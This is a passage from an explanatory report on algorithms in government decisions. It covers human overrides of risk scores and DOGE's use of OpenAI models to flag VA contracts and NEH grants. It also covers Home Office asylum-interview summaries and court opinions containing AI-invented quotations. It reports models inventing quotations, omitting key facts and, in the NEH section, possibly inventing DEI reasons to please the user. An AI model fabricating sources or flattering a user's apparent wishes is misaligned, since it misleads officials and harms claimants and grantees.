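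Overrides can also add bias. Kentucky introduced a rule that judges should release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money unless they gave a reason for doing otherwise. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges departed from the rule more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same moderate risk. In Allegheny, however, staff reduced a racial disparity, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). Following the score alone would have led to a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and White children investigated, and the staff's decisions reduced it to 9 points. Human discretion therefore doesn't always make disparities worse, although the smaller gap doesn't prove that staff chose the right children to investigate.

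A departure from the score isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia, where judges receive risk scores at sentencing. Among people who would otherwise go to prison for nonviolent crimes, the state hoped to divert the lowest-risk quarter. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

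Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Judges therefore often gave young defendants lighter sentences than the scores suggested. In a study that counted only reoffending, this leniency would look like poor judgement. If judges had strictly followed the scores, they would have achieved some of the promised benefits but also sent many more young people to prison, which few people had asked for.

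*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. Replacing the judges with the score would have made the decisions worse, mainly by imposing bail on more people who didn't need it. Judges can therefore do worse than one algorithm and better than another, so a government can't assume either result for its own tool.

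### Oversight rules that excuse bad tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to introduce a faulty tool, because an agency that promises a human decision can avoid showing that the tool works. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker rather than on the people who chose the tool.

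A good deal of evidence supports the second argument. HMRC told auditors that it made no automated decisions because a staff member stopped each payment, and Australia's health department blamed its assessors. The first argument is too sweeping, since Allegheny's staff did much of what an oversight policy would require. But they had advantages that a policy can't create just by mandating a human decision.

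Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, and the public would get to review this evidence before the agency could start using the algorithm. This could delay useful tools, and a small council might not be able to afford the experiment. For a system that allocates care to hundreds of thousands of people, the delay and expense seem modest.

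### When an override helps

Overrides help most when reviewers have relevant information that the tool lacks, and when the tool makes enough mistakes to be worth correcting. Home-care assessors have such information, because they meet or speak to the person and the algorithm doesn't use their notes. It is unknown whether the algorithm makes enough mistakes. Staff also need time to check its results, and correcting a result shouldn't take much more effort than accepting it.

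Even then, an agency should expect some staff to override well and others badly. It can find out which by having staff record their own judgement before they see the score, then following up the cases where the two differ. Australia could do this before restoring the override everywhere. A second assessor could interview a random sample of older people without seeing the first assessment and recommend a level. If the two assessors usually agree with each other but not with the algorithm, the formula is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the algorithm, the government's argument for consistency is much stronger.

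## Language models given short instructions

Australia's home-care algorithm was built on data from about 22,000 assessments. With a language model, an official can start sorting cases within an afternoon, without any past data. The official writes an instruction, called a *prompt*, and a program sends it to the model with the text of each file. The prompt replaces the target, the weights and the cut-off, though it may contain no numbers.

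Suppose the benefits office in the invented town asks a model about every file, "Could this household have been overpaid?" The truthful answer is nearly always yes. If the office instead asks, "Does a payslip in this file show higher wages than the benefit record?", it gets a much shorter and more useful list. The two questions have different targets and very different cut-offs. The office also has to decide how much of each file to send, which is another parameter, and what should happen if the text doesn't contain the answer.

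### A contract tool written in two days

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and has about 76,000 contracts with private companies. In February 2025, President Trump ordered a review of agencies' contracts within 30 days. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, assigned the VA's review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government. He finished the first version of a tool to sort the contracts on his second day. ProPublica obtained the code and the list it produced, and reported on them that June.

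The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the total value, then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could do without. The main test was whether the contract directly supported patient care. The other criteria in the prompt were whether VA staff could do the work, whether the price was reasonable, and whether the contract concerned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the administration wanted to stop funding. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

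Several of the contracts were for internet service. In one answer, the model described this as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", according to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts. That is true, but a hospital can't treat patients for long without internet service. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of that analysis, includes part of the prompt, which also required the model to spare computer infrastructure "directly supporting patient care". Internet service may or may not qualify, depending on how one reads "directly".

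Some of the questions required information beyond what was in a contract. For example, whether the VA can do a job itself depends on its staff, and it had a hiring freeze at the time. The model still flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their tasks as easy to bring in-house.

Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt after seeing results, but the only clarifications that ProPublica could link to earlier errors dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. Lavingia thought somebody at DOGE had probably complained that the tool wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only the false negatives tends to produce more false positives, much as lowering a cut-off does.

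### The first 10,000 characters

The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. Other OpenAI models accepted over 50 times as much text, enough for almost any contract.

For one contract, the first step returned "not found" in every field. The second step still flagged the contract, citing a lack of evidence of essential medical work. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text described them as critical safety devices. The tool counted missing information against the contract, as HMRC did with parents who didn't answer its letters.

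Showing a model only the first few pages of each contract causes errors even if the model reads them perfectly. Suppose a hospital needs 400 of its 1,000 contracts, but in 100 of those 400, the sentence that shows this comes later in the document. If the model must flag every contract unless the text shows that it supports care, it will flag the 600 unnecessary contracts and 100 necessary ones.

The contract values were wrong for other reasons. The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the model had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it picked an irrelevant number. The correct values were in a public database, so the tool didn't need a model to find them. More than a thousand identical values, adding up to about $37 billion, should also have prompted someone to check them.

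The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said the VA cancels contracts only after several reviews by its own staff. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said that VA staff had later corrected the values and that he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says". It is unclear how careful the staff reviews were. Before Lavingia arrived, employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their responses to 255 characters.

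ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. This doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations. Two dozen is about 1.2% of the flagged contracts, and the VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total, or 0.8% of all its contracts. The true number of flagged contracts cancelled may be much higher, but the VA has not published the details needed to check.

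### Humanities grants and the words "at all"

In early April 2025, DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports research, museums and archives. Scholars' associations and grant holders sued. The ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how DOGE chose the grants.

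NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant they had marked as not applicable and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to reply in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and then giving a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

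These are some of the projects that ChatGPT linked to DEI:

| Project | Reason given, in short |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | Helps people understand Roman history and law |
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts | Shares cultural heritage |
| A history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes | The industry influenced local officials |
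| Digitising antique books with movable flaps | Promotes "inclusivity in digitization efforts" |

The words "at all" set a cut-off close to zero. With no definition of DEI, almost any project about a people's past can pass it, which may explain the Dutch house. The low cut-off doesn't explain the building codes, where the model seems to have given a bad answer. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT supplied reasons because the repeated requests suggested that Fox wanted them. That is plausible, but nobody tested it. One test would be to ask whether each project was unrelated to DEI and see how often ChatGPT still answered "Yes".

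The explanations are poor evidence of how ChatGPT reached its answers. A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on what came before. Because the reply had to begin with "Yes" or "No", the explanation came after the answer and only had to fit it. Asking for the reasons first can help, though even then they may not be what determined the answer.

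The label wasn't always the reason for ending a grant either, so a "No" from ChatGPT gave little protection. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 Biden-era grants. McMahon found that it ended 1,057 of them solely because it had linked them to DEI, which leaves roughly 420 others.

NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare grants whose stated reasons showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. In court, the government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

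On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to end the grants. She ordered the government to reverse the terminations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the government appealed on 6 July. On 5 August, McMahon reserved 2.5% of the grant money for possible legal fees.

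DOGE would still have lost its case if ChatGPT had classified the grants more accurately. ChatGPT also flagged a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust, because it would "amplify marginalized voices". Fox testified that he agreed with this label, so here the model did what he wanted. McMahon held that the government could not end a grant for that reason. Congress had also expressly authorised NEH to support work on minority cultures, so a model that answered Fox's question perfectly would have flagged many of the projects Congress intended it to support.

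### Summaries of asylum interviews

Since April 2026, caseworkers at Britain's Home Office have had access to a language model's summaries of asylum interviews. The transcripts can exceed 50 pages, so a summary has to leave out most of the interview, even though a claim may depend on one sentence.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilot, in which caseworkers with summaries logged 334 cases and a comparison group logged 95. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. A check of a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

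However, specialists had read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore shows little about how caseworkers deal with a faulty summary. It was also small, and the caseworkers reported their own times. In a survey of users, about six of the 26 who answered (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, so doubtful statements were slow to check.

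Specialists have checked 203 summaries since the full launch. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. The pilot used a different test, so these figures don't support the conclusion in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, that the error rate is higher than in the pilot. A summary now fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on this doesn't make it fail.

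Open Rights Group also objects that the Home Office checked only 0.3% of the summaries. If specialists chose them at random, the 203 summaries checked are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points. In the pilot, specialists removed faulty summaries before caseworkers read them. Nobody does this now, which is a bigger problem than the sample size. The Home Office handles about 17,500 cases a month. If each has a summary and 22% are faulty, caseworkers receive nearly 4,000 faulty summaries a month.

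The minister responsible, Norris (2026), defended the government in *Asylum* by telling Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. That goes a little too far, because people can read faster when they already know the outline of a case, and some caseworkers used the summaries to refresh their memory. But the Home Office can't assume that caseworkers read just as carefully in two thirds of the time. It could find out by giving some of them test cases in which the summary omits an important fact.

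Claimants are the people most likely to notice an omission. They may correct the interview record, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them that it used AI. It has also refused to publish the prompt, so outsiders can't check which facts the Home Office tells the model to include. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

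### Court opinions with invented quotations

In June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities case that attributed made-up quotations to other rulings (Bloomberg Law, 2025). Defence lawyers pointed out errors three weeks later, and he withdrew the opinion. In a letter explaining the mistake, Neals (2025) wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that his office had released an early draft before its usual checks.

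Another federal judge, Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew a ruling. His clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together information from the case file, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. The alleged errors included parties who weren't in the case, misquoted law and statements from four people who had nothing to do with it, according to MeriTalk.

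People involved in the cases found the errors in both rulings because they read them closely and knew what the rulings should contain. Asylum claimants can't check their summaries this way. Invented quotations are easier to detect than omissions, since anyone can look up the source. Wingate now requires a second independent review and a printed copy of every case cited, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. This should catch an invented case whichever tool produced it. Neals has put his ban on AI drafting in writing, but he had already banned it orally when the intern used ChatGPT.

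A ban also gives up possible benefits. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, wrote a 130-page ruling himself and then had an AI tool draft the findings of fact. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that his results suggest fact-checked AI drafts could save time. But Rodriguez had just written the ruling, so he was unusually well prepared to check the draft. A judge who began with the AI's version would probably take longer to check it and miss more errors.

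### Which errors a better model would fix

Some of these failures come from outdated models. Current models can read a whole contract at once and are much less likely to copy the wrong figure or invent a quotation. Omissions are harder to eliminate. In a small test of four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, Illingworth found that the errors had gone but the omissions remained.

Newer models are somewhat better at detecting what an instruction leaves out, but in Zhang and Coston's child-welfare experiment, giving full instructions helped far more than using a newer model.

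A better model would not have supplied a definition of DEI for Fox or shown the VA which jobs its staff had time to do. It might have detected that the question was unclear, but a 120-character reply that begins with "Yes" or "No" leaves little room to explain that. An office can partly solve this by allowing a third answer, "cannot tell from this text", and sending those cases to a person, as should have happened with the ceiling-lift contract.

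Fox chose grants that NEH staff had already marked as not applicable, so real connections to DEI were probably rare among them. If they were rare, even a fairly accurate model could have been wrong about most of the grants it flagged. Every "Yes" contradicted people who knew the grants, which should have prompted a second look.

Before relying on a prompt, an office should try a second wording that its staff consider equivalent. Suppose each version flags 200 of the same 1,000 files, but only 150 files are on both lists. The totals match, but the result for 100 files depends on which wording the office uses. Staff can then read those 100 files to find out what the prompt left unspecified.
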